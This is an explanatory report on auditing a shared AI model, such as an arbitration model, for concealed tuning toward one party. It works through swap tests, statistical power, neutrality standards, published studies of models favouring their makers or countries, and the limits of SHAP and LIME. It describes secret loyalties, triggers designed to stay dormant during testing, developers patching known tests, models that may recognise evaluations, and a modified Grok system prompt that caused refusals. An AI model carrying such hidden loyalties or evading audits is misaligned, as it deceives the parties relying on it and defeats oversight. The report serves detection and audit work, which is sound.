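# Auditing a Shared AI Model for Hidden Tuning When the Auditors Have Conflicting Interests

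## What is a shared AI model, and how could it be tuned toward one party?

A shared AI model is a model whose outputs are relied on by two or more parties with opposed interests. It may decide a claim between them, forecast something they all need to know, or check whether each has kept an agreement. A lean is a systematic tendency of the model's outputs to favour one party. Hidden tuning is a lean that someone deliberately put into the model and concealed from those who rely on it. Auditing for hidden tuning is hard because a concealed lean can go unnoticed in ordinary use, and because most of those willing to pay for an audit would prefer one result to the other.

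The running example in this report is an invented dispute. Kessler Builders converted a warehouse for Dunmore Properties and finished seven weeks late, and Dunmore has withheld the final $180,000 of the price. Kessler argues that a flood caused the delay and that the contract allows extra time for floods. Dunmore replies that the contract requires written notice of any delay within ten days, and that Kessler only telephoned. The two companies agree to submit their papers to the same language model, a program that responds to text with text, and to accept its award. The model awards Kessler $60,000. Kessler now suspects that somebody tuned the model to favour owners. If the award had been $170,000, Dunmore would suspect that somebody had tuned it to favour builders.

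Arbitration already comes close to this. An AI system now works on two-party construction cases, with a human arbitrator who authorises each award (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). States that share a river face a similar problem. *Ethical Governance of AI and Blockchain in Shared Water Systems* (Kanyama and Bhunu Shava, 2026) warns that some southern African governments may come to depend on systems they cannot fully verify or contest. Such systems' outputs can also inform assessments of whether each state is complying with its obligations, so checks on international agreements are another example.

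### Where a lean can enter

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Training adjusts them to bring the model's outputs closer to the ones its developer wants. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write explicit instructions and a security tool can flag an altered line. Tampered training data leaves no such obvious trace in the finished model. Kessler's lawyers could obtain every weight and still not find a written instruction to favour the owner.

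Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns to predict how that text continues. The resulting base model reflects the mix of material in that text. For example, if most published writing on building disputes comes from law firms that act for owners, the pretraining text will contain more versions of the owner's arguments, and more polished ones, than of the contractor's.

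The imbalance in training text can be large between states. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles and measured how much of the web text available for training comes from such outlets. The share was substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A case study in the paper found that Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposite positions on Crimea, so it matters which of them supplied more of the text. Still, a skewed dataset is weak evidence about the finished model. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same data can produce a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it.

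A base model only continues text. Post-training, the later training that shapes how it answers, teaches it to follow a procedure and draft an award. Typically, people write sample answers or mark the better of two answers, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The developer of a model that arbitrates construction disputes might use past awards and examples labelled by experts. If those experts spent their careers defending owners, their labels may favour owners even if every label is honest. Someone who wanted the model to favour one party could get the same effect by deliberately choosing experts or awards that favour that party.

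The third route needs no training. The company that runs the service places a text called the system prompt before the parties' documents. It sets out the model's role and rules, and the parties usually never see it. Adding one sentence, such as "construe notice requirements strictly", could defeat most of Kessler's claim. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) describes a real case at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. xAI's head of engineering said that a modified system prompt had made Grok refuse queries that surfaced sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company running the service also decides which documents the model may look up as it answers, and that choice can tilt the result in much the same way.

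Finally, models change after the parties have agreed to use them. The developer replaces the weights with a newer version, or somebody edits the prompt or the surrounding software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, warns that such changes can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A party with influence over the service could leave the model alone while the auditors test it and have the prompt changed the week after.

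### Inherited lean, open choice and hidden tuning

Suppose an auditor establishes that the model favours owners in disputes about late notice. There are at least three possible explanations, and the award is $60,000 under each. It may be an inherited lean, if owners won most such cases in the awards used for training and nobody at the developer noticed. It may be an open policy choice, if the arbitration service decided that written notice rules should bind strictly and printed this in the rules that both companies accepted. Or it may be hidden tuning, if somebody added the same rule to the system prompt, or trained it into the weights, without telling anyone.

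The three differ in whether anyone intended the lean and whether they disclosed it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes both elements in its definition of a secretly loyal model, which is one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper contrasts such models with overt loyalties, such as directives in a published specification of the model's behaviour, which public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to correct. An executive order from the White House (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can easily find out about them. It also directs that vendors be allowed to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or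 evaluations. A model with a lean can therefore comply, provided users can find out about it.

Disclosing a choice about how a model is trained does not make that choice neutral. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data was filtered to remove Russian-language text on certain topics. The paper explains that Russian law suppresses alternative views, so web text on those topics mostly carries a single, state-endorsed one. A Russian party to a dispute might consider the filter biased, while a Ukrainian party might consider a model without it biased. But because the policy is public, both can read it and argue about it before they agree to use the model, which they could not do if the tuning were hidden.

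The causes of a lean are hard to tell apart from outside. Finke and Casper found that models from four of seven AI companies discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies', but they could not determine why. They suggest that a company might have intended this, or might have caused it by accident, for example by training on internal documents in which employees speak well of their employer. They also raise the possibility that a model developed the tendency by itself, as a goal that nobody gave it, which would not fit neatly into any of the three histories.

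The categories also don't cover a developer that discovers an inherited lean in its own tests and doesn't disclose it. Nobody tuned the model, but the developer is still hiding the lean, and Kessler loses as much money as if someone had tuned it.

### Leans towards a name, leans towards an argument, and triggers

A model can have an identity lean or a position lean. An identity lean depends on who the party is, so swapping the names changes the award. For example, the model might award $60,000 to Kessler Builders but $110,000 to a different contractor on identical papers. A position lean favours the kind of claim or argument that one party usually makes, whoever makes it. For example, contractors are usually the ones who must give notice, so a strict reading of notice clauses disadvantages contractors as a group, and swapping the names would not change the award.

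Experiments with models as judges suggest that a model can largely ignore who the parties are and still strongly prefer some kinds of argument. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on human judges, based on a war crimes case, in which the researchers varied the strength of the legal precedent and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The human judges tended to discount the precedent and rule for the sympathetic defendant, while the language models followed the law and disregarded sympathy. A follow-up with the newer GPT-5, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), again found that the model did not favour the more sympathetic party. These models are older than the current ones, and sympathy is only one way identity can matter. The pattern is still bad news for Kessler, because a human judge might forgive a builder who telephoned during a flood, but a model that holds to the text would not,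 whoever the builder was. Whether that strictness is a defect or simply what the law requires depends on the standard of neutrality.

A hidden lean can be active only under a certain condition, called a trigger. In the contractor's case, the trigger could be Dunmore's name, a phrase in the standard contract that a group of owners uses, or a claim above a certain sum. Banerjee and Aarne describe designs that require several triggers at once, so that the behaviour stays dormant while the developer tests the model. A lean that requires both the owners' contract phrase and a claim above $150,000 would affect Kessler's case but almost none of the trial cases.

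Banerjee and Aarne also rank the ways of subverting a model by sophistication. A general bias ranks lowest because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. Behaviour that waits for a trigger ranks next. A secret loyalty that needs no specific trigger ranks highest, because the model itself works out how to advance somebody's interests in any situation. Such a model might treat one invoice generously and another sceptically, with no fixed rule for an auditor to discover.

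### What an auditor can examine

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on the result. An audit has two parts. Evaluation measures a property of the model, such as how often it finds for the owner when the evidence is balanced. Verification confirms or refutes a particular statement, such as a developer's assurance that no property company was involved in the training.

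With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still submit thousands of invented building disputes and compare the awards. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted these terms from software testing. It also counts training the model further as white-box access, since this can reveal dormant behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the auditor partial information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

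Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, where the tester learns how the whole vehicle behaves without inspecting each part. They argue that this is more than enough in many cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter. They add that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

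Much of this disagreement arises because people have different faults in mind. A reasonable number of tests will expose a model that favours owners in every notice dispute. If the model favours owners only when a trigger is present, tests will detect the bias only if somebody happens to include that trigger. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on this second kind of fault.

Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that such access typically excludes it. An auditor who reports "white-box access" therefore tells Kessler little unless they also list what they could inspect.

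Even complete access to the model leaves intent and disclosure unsettled, since these are facts about people. Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Brundage and colleagues give a long inventory of such records, and the ones most useful for tracing a lean differ by route:

| Where the lean entered | Records that could show it |
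|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Sources of the text, filtering rules, and the reasons given for them |
| Post-training | Labelled examples, guidance to the people who labelled them, saved copies of the model from before and after |
| Written instructions | Every version of the system prompt, with dates and approvals |
| Later updates | Version histories, system logs, request tickets, approval emails |

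Board minutes, past complaints and interviews with staff can fill gaps, especially about who wanted a change and why. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Who audits, and what each stands to gain

Scrutiny of this kind is expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, well above the $180,000 that Kessler and Dunmore are fighting over. Few parties to an ordinary dispute could pay for such an audit alone, though the developer often could. The estimate is for safety and security audits of leading AI companies, and a narrow test for one kind of lean might cost much less.

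An auditor paid by the developer has a financial interest in keeping it satisfied. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" in that arrangement and point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An assessor who publishes an awkward finding may also lose access to the developer's next model.

An expert sent by one party has a more obvious interest. After the award, Kessler's expert benefits from finding a lean, and Dunmore's from finding none. Before the award, neither company knows who will lose, so both have some reason to want a thorough search. An auditor whom they appoint jointly doesn't answer to a single client but needs both companies to agree to the next appointment, and so may be tempted to write a report vague enough to offend neither.

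A public body takes no fee from either side, but it can have a stake of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the only agencies positioned to monitor government AI models for secret loyalties are in the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. That conflict may be remote in a private building dispute, but when two countries share a river, a national agency that audits the forecasting model works for one of the parties.

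## How can a lean be measured, and against what standard of neutrality?

Whichever party audits the model, the opposing party is more likely to accept a measurement it can repeat. The swap test is easy to repeat because it needs only black-box access. The auditor gives the model the same case twice, with the parties' names exchanged the second time, and compares the answers. If only the names changed, any systematic difference in the answers must come from them.

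### The swap test, step by step

The auditor starts with a set of invented disputes that either side could reasonably win, since a small lean cannot change the result of a hopeless case. Each dispute has two versions, one with Dunmore as the claimant and one with Kessler. Everything attached to the names, such as addresses and signatures, moves with them. "Kessler Builders" would have to become something like "Kessler Ltd", because swapping the names would otherwise have a property company converting a warehouse for a builder, and the model might react to that oddity.

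The auditor gives the model each version in a separate conversation. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of models acting as judges, did this so that the model could not compare the alternatives. Answers vary between runs, so the auditor may run each version several times. For each case, let p be the rate at which the model finds for the claimant when the claimant is Dunmore, and q the rate when the claimant is Kessler. The estimated identity lean is the mean of p − q over all cases. A mean of 0.05 indicates that Dunmore, as claimant, wins five more cases in a hundred than Kessler would on the same papers.

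The order of the papers also matters. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight models compare pairs of chatbot responses that contained advertising, then swapped the order of each pair. On average, 31% of the verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders. If Dunmore's papers come first in both versions, the auditor cannot tell a preference for Dunmore from a preference for whatever comes first. Running each version in both orders solves this, but takes four prompts per case.

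Refusals to answer count as results. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. An audit that discarded refusals as missing data would have missed most of that difference. An arbitration model could show a similar lean by giving one party an award and asking the other for more documents.

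### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the auditor runs 400 pairs, with each version run once. In 300 of them, swapping the names doesn't change the result. In 60, the claimant wins only when it is Dunmore, and in 40 only when it is Kessler. The mean of p − q is (60 − 40) ÷ 400, or 0.05, and the standard deviation of the 400 differences is about 0.5. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs, which is 20, gives a standard error of about 0.025. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.001 to 0.099.

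The interval just excludes zero, so Kessler's expert can report a lean towards Dunmore, though its true size might be anything from negligible to almost 0.10. If the true lean is 0.05, the expert was also somewhat lucky to detect it, because a test with 400 pairs will find a lean of that size only about half the time.

The chance of detecting a lean of a given size is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out how to calculate the sample size for paired comparisons of language models. For the swap test, the calculation comes down to

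n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ lean)²

where 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives 80% power. Detecting a lean of 0.05 takes 784 pairs. Detecting a lean of 0.01 takes about 19,600, because a lean one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many pairs. A lean of 0.01 is small in any one dispute, but over 10,000 claims it would give the favoured party about 100 extra wins.

Writing 19,600 different building disputes is much harder than running a model 19,600 times, so an auditor might write 200 and run each of them 98 times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, addresses the mistake of treating repeated samples as independent, which makes the standard error look smaller than it is. Repetition gives a more precise result for those 200 disputes but gives little information about how the model would treat a new one. The same problem arises if the auditor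 produces thousands of near-copies from a few templates.

Even if the 400 pairs had produced a mean of exactly zero, the interval would run from −0.049 to 0.049, so Dunmore's expert could rule out a large lean but not one of 0.03. If either expert tests many subgroups separately, some will show a lean by chance.

An auditor needs to know how many verdicts change for no good reason. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on short decision scenarios from ten fields, including insurance claims and the merits of legal cases. Swapping names or other marks of identity changed 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing only punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym changed about 5%, so the effect of names was within the noise.

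That result doesn't exclude an identity lean, because a flip rate counts changes in both directions. Random flips roughly cancel out in the mean of p − q, but even a few flips that all favour Dunmore add up. Basu and Chakraborty also found that changing a source's credentials had more effect than changing names, altering 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% of investment recommendations. Dunmore's eminent expert witness may therefore be a bigger risk to Kessler than Dunmore's name.

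### What exchanging the names cannot find

The swap test misses a position lean, such as a very strict reading of notice clauses. Both versions of the case contain the same telephone call and the same missing letter, so the strict reading lowers p and q equally and their difference stays at zero.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found that some models lean towards the status quo. He gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and asked them to vote. Grok 4.20 voted yes on three and Mistral Large on eight. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so a test for favouritism between left and right would find little. An arbitration model with the same lean would favour respondents, because the lean helps whoever is defending the status quo.

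Whether 45 noes out of 48 amount to a lean depends on how many of the proposals deserved a no, so finding a position lean requires an agreed standard of right answers. Kessler and Dunmore might agree on 400 test cases, 200 that the builder should win and 200 that the owner should win. If the model wrongly rules against the builder in 40 cases and against the owner in only 10, its error rates are 20% and 5%, a gap far too large to be chance. But if the two companies disagree about which builders deserved to win, the same awards show only that the model is strict.

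The form of the test cases also matters. Barmettler also gave models a Swiss policy questionnaire, on which they agreed most with the parties of the left. On the referenda, most of them agreed more with the centre, and a model's questionnaire answers did not predict how it voted. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda two, so the sizes of the differences are hard to compare. Still, asking a model whether it believes in strict notice clauses is probably a poor substitute for testing it on a case file.

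### Three candidate standards of neutrality

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to agree on because the parties only have to decide which facts should make no difference, not who should win. But a model can treat everybody equally and still be wrong in a way that hurts one side, as with the strict reading of notice clauses.

Unequal treatment and unequal accuracy can also occur separately. *LLMs on Trial* distinguishes them by comparing the sentences models give defendants with those given in real cases. To adapt the idea, suppose the correct award is $60,000, and the model gives $50,000 to Kessler and $70,000 to another builder on identical case documents. The two errors are the same size, but Kessler receives $20,000 less. Equal treatment is also hard to test when the parties' positions are physically different. An auditor can swap the names of two states on a river, but swapping their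 positions would also change who controls the water.

An auditor could fill in the missing right answers with expert decisions, either by asking experienced arbitrators to decide the test cases or by using past awards, and then measure which side the model favours when it departs from them. But experts have leans too. In the war crimes experiment that *Judge AI* repeated, sympathy for the defendant swayed the 31 US federal judges but not the model. Law students who had decided the same case also followed precedent more closely than the judges did. An auditor who took the judges' decisions as the standard would find the model too hard on sympathetic defendants, even though the judges are too soft by the standard of precedent. More data would not settle which standard is right, because the disagreement is about what judges ought to do.

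Published decisions are also an unusual sample of disputes, since most disputes settle. The model may also have been trained on those decisions. GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss electorate on 97.9% of Barmettler's referenda, but some of that agreement could come from memorized results. For the models he could check, Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement on votes held after their release, although there were few such votes. New test cases avoid the memorization problem, but the parties then have to pay experts to decide them.

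The unmodified base model is the third candidate. Comparing it with the finished model isolates what the developer changed after pretraining, which is one place someone could hide a lean. The objection is that the base model has its own leans. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured how well ten models predict political texts across 37 languages. Texts from social-democratic parties were consistently easier to predict than those from far-left, far-right and nationalist parties. The models also tended to translate the less predictable texts worse, and this held when predictability was measured with the base model.

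A base model trained mostly on owners' arguments could start with a lean towards owners. If the developer then removed the lean, comparing the tuned model with the base model would show a shift towards builders, and Dunmore could call that tuning. The comparison can help auditors find out when a lean appeared, but it cannot show which of the two models is neutral.

The best available combination for Kessler and Dunmore is probably equal treatment for the names and a set of expert answers for the arguments. They would need to agree on those answers before either sees what the model does, because afterwards each will know which answers help its case.

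### Models on their own makers

Researchers applied versions of these methods to widely used models in 2026. Finke and Casper tested whether models go easy on the companies that made them. They compared models rather than exchanging company names, because a true story about one company becomes false when it names another. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompts, such as a request for a summary or a question about whether to boycott the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was.

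The analysis adjusts for some models giving more favourable answers in general and for some stories being worse than others. It then measures whether a company's models are unusually favourable to that company. On its scale, 0 is no partiality, and +1 would mean answers as favourable as possible about the model's own maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else.

| Company | Estimated partiality | 95% interval |
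|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The scoring models were not told which company had made the model they were scoring, and a separate check found no sign that they favoured their own makers. But the measure is relative, so xAI's score would also be positive if Grok were fair to xAI and the other companies' models were unfairly harsh to it.

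Some of the partiality may be selective doubt. A keyword search flagged 22% of the answers Anthropic's models gave about Anthropic as questioning whether a story was genuine, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. A model that arbitrates could similarly favour Dunmore by requiring stronger proof from Kessler for the same kind of fact.

At all four companies whose models showed a measurable effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that this might be a real trend, a coincidence, or a result of newer models being better at recognising a test. The last possibility would undermine every method in this section.

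### Before and after post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used the base model as their reference point. They tested seven base models and their post-trained versions, from four Chinese companies and three Western ones. They gave each model short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The study covered 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

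Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' places in each account and also asked the opposite question, which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose it for one question and not the other. Their main analysis keeps only the 31 of 79 accounts for which the two questions usually produced opposite answers.

The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given country. Zero means even odds, and +3 means about 20 to 1 in favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China in English, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91.

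Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but it is about 21-fold, because the change from −0.15 to +2.91 is 3.06 and e^3.06 is about 21. Their figure is e^2.91, which compares the post-trained model with even odds instead of with its base model. The error doesn't affect their argument.

The evidence for a general pattern is weaker than the evidence for Qwen. After post-training, all three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, so six of the seven moved in the direction of their maker's country or region. Seven tosses of a fair coin will land on the same side at least six times in one out of eight trials. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a stronger result (p = 0.032), but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

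The base models may also only appear neutral. The method measures the probability that a model answers "A" or "B", and a base model may not treat the text as a question. Mistral's base model gave those two answers a combined probability of 0.04% in English. Bladon and Bent accept that base models might have preferences this method doesn't detect, so the title of their paper overstates what they established.

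Several of their further checks matter to anyone designing a swap test:

- Made-up names did not remove identity. Among eight invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, and Mistral put "Bretherland" on top.
- Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on one version of the question from +3.09 to +1.37. The parties could not rely on such an instruction to remove a lean.
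- When Qwen explained itself briefly before answering, its final choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents, although the probabilities behind them still favoured China. This check used only 60 answers, but it suggests testing a model in the form in which the parties will use it.

### Requests that shift power

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied whom models are willing to help. They wrote 576 requests for help with gaining power, taking it from someone, or making someone lose it. They added 192 control requests that models often refuse but that shift no power. They varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected, swapped the two nationalities, and counted refusals by 24 models, 12 American and 12 Chinese.

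They measured lean as (b − c) ÷ (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of requests whose outcome changed in each direction. For the 400 building disputes above, this would be (60 − 40) ÷ (60 + 40), or 0.20, while the mean of p − q was 0.05. The first figure measures how one-sided the changes are, and the second measures how much they alter the results overall. An audit should report both, because a party could make the same audit sound alarming or trivial by quoting only one.

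In PowerBench, Martorell and colleagues exchanged the American and Chinese sides and found that average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But individual models' changes were more one-sided than chance would explain, by 0.14 on average. For calibration, they also exchanged pairs of neutral countries, where no lean should appear, and the figure was −0.004. An auditor of an arbitration model could calibrate the same way by exchanging two companies that have no connection to the dispute.

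Models were more reluctant to help American users take power from others than to help others take it from Americans. When nobody had to lose power, the models slightly favoured the American user. The pattern did not depend on whether the developer was American or Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its lean. Bladon and Bent's result points the other way, but they tested much smaller models on a different task.

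Martorell and colleagues detected no national lean in the control requests. Whether an auditor finds a lean can therefore depend on the choice of test cases. If the model favours Dunmore only in disputes about late notice, an auditor who tests it on a thousand disputes about defective paint will not detect the lean.

### The language of the prompt

Parties from different countries may also submit their papers in different languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that, in disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Barmettler found that consistency across languages varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referenda,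 but Mistral did so on only 50%.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these language studies, covering 11 models, 16 languages, 14 topics and about 74,000 passages. Each model wrote passages for a position, against it, and from a neutral standpoint. A statistical classifier then placed the neutral passages on a line between that model's passages for and against. This avoids having to decide what a neutral text on immigration looks like. But it measures whether a model is consistent across languages, and a model could be equally unfair in all of them.

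Systematic variation made up only 12% of all the variation in where the neutral passages fell. The other 88% came mostly from how the researchers worded the request. Differences connected with language explained 62% of the systematic variation, or about 7.5% of all the variation, while differences between models explained 12% of the systematic variation. An auditor who uses a single wording may therefore mistake the effect of that wording for a lean in the model.

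The effect of language also depended on the topic, so a fixed correction for a language such as Turkish would not remove it. Amayuelas and colleagues used a single set of translated phrases, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the language from that of the translation.

They also had another model grade the responses to matched requests to argue for and against each position. It rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and almost always in favour of the "for" side. Two other grading models found the same pattern but at different rates, the lowest about 3%.

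Two studies had different results on whether models share a pattern across languages. Amayuelas and colleagues, who measured the slant of texts, could predict one model's results fairly well from the average of the other ten. In PowerBench, which measured refusals, each model refused more in some languages than in others, but the languages differed from model to model, so the effects largely cancelled out on average. An auditor therefore has to test the particular model on the particular kind of decision, in the languages that the parties will use.

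If two states share a river, and the upstream state files in Portuguese and the downstream state in English, a lean towards English is also a lean towards the downstream state. A test conducted entirely in English would miss it. The auditor should therefore add a step to the swap test by submitting each state's case in both languages and swapping the languages separately from the names.

### What the numbers say about intent

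These measurements show little about whether anyone intended the leans. Bladon and Bent's comparison is the most informative, because it suggests that Qwen's preference for China became measurable during post-training. But they could not tell whether the preference was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or when to refuse. PowerBench gives some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that developers tune their models to favour their own country, since American and Chinese models leaned the same way, but it does not rule out hidden tuning in any one of the 24 models.

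An audit can find no lean in a model that has been tuned, because the test cases may not contain the trigger. The average can also stay the same while the treatment of individual parties changes. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, a change that did not show in its average position.

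Kessler could therefore have a sound estimate of a 0.05 lean in Dunmore's favour and still not know whether anyone had put the lean there. Models saved at each stage of post-training would help, because the auditor could run the same swap test on each and see when the lean appeared. Bladon and Bent recommend this as the next step, but the companies they studied have not disclosed enough about their training to make it possible.

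## Do explanations of a model's decisions show whether it is tuned?

Kessler could also ask why the model awarded $60,000. If somebody had tuned it to favour owners, an explanation might show, for example, that Dunmore's name counted for more than the flood. The explanation could be post-hoc, meaning that a separate program computes it after the model has made its decision, or it could be the reasoning that a language model writes out itself. Either kind can give an auditor ideas about what to test, but cannot establish that a model is free of hidden tuning. Whoever supplies a post-hoc explanation can usually choose among several correct ones, and models often omit something that changed the answer from their written reasoning.

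### How LIME and SHAP work

The two standard post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to one output. They are easiest to follow on a model that reads a table of facts instead of a file of documents. Suppose the table lists how many weeks late the builder finished, the size of the claim, and how many days the builder took to give written notice.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model with a much simpler formula that only has to be accurate near one case. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the procedure:

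1. Create a few hundred variants of the case by changing its facts at random, and record the model's output for each.
2. Give each variant a weight of exp(−d² ÷ σ²), where d is its distance from the real case. Close variants count most, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Fit a linear formula to the outputs, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.
4. Report the largest coefficients as the explanation.

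In symbols, the third step finds the coefficients w that minimise

Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + penalty(w)

where zᵢ is a variant, πᵢ is its weight and f(zᵢ) is the model's output for it.

The result depends on how much the variants differ from the case. Suppose the builder gave notice on day 30, and the model rejects every claim with notice given after day 10. If the variants move the date by only a few days, none of them crosses the deadline, and LIME gives the date a coefficient of about zero. If they move it by several weeks, the date may have the largest coefficient.

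SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to share a group's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from a baseline case, switches the inputs one at a time to their values in the real case, and records how much each switch changes the output. The order of the switches can matter, so it averages over all possible orders. The credit for input i is

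φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output.

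With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so programs estimate the credits. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes LIME and SHAP as solving the same fitting problem, with SHAP taking its weights from game theory.

### Three correct explanations of one output

Suppose a simple screening model sends a dispute to a full hearing (an output of 1) only if the contractor was late (a) and the owner changed the plans (b). Both happened, and the arbitration service charges the hearing fee to whichever party's conduct explains the output. The SHAP credits depend entirely on the baseline:

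| Baseline | Credit for lateness (a) | Credit for the change of plans (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happened | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the contractor was late | 0 | 1 |
| Only the owner changed the plans | 1 | 0 |

With two inputs there are only two orders to average. If neither event happened in the baseline, switching on the first event leaves the output at 0 and switching on the second raises it to 1. Lateness and the change of plans each come second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. But if the contractor was already late in the baseline, switching lateness to its real value changes nothing in either order, and the change of plans gets all the credit.

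These calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions, such as why this late project went to a hearing when other late projects did not. Kessler would choose the baseline in which only the contractor was late, because it puts the whole fee on Dunmore, while Dunmore would choose the one in which only the plans changed.

In practice, SHAP often averages the credits over a reference set of past cases, which makes the choice of reference less obvious. If 90 of 100 past disputes involved only a late contractor and the other 10 involved neither event, lateness gets 0.05 of the credit and the change of plans gets 0.95. A party could defend that reference set by saying it is simply the service's own records.

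### The argument that the ambiguity cannot be removed

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no technical improvement will solve this problem when the people who supply an explanation and those who receive it have opposed interests. Developers debugging their own model benefit from several explanations, because each may point to a different fault. But a bank that has refused a loan has reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

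The applicant cannot show that the bank picked the wrong explanation method. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, only a relation between inputs and outputs, and each explanation method summarises a different aspect of that relation. An examiner can reject a method that ignores the model altogether, but many reasonable methods will remain, each with several reasonable settings.

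In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four explanation methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction by the same model. In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction they shared. The researchers also looked at counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a German credit dataset, a typical model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

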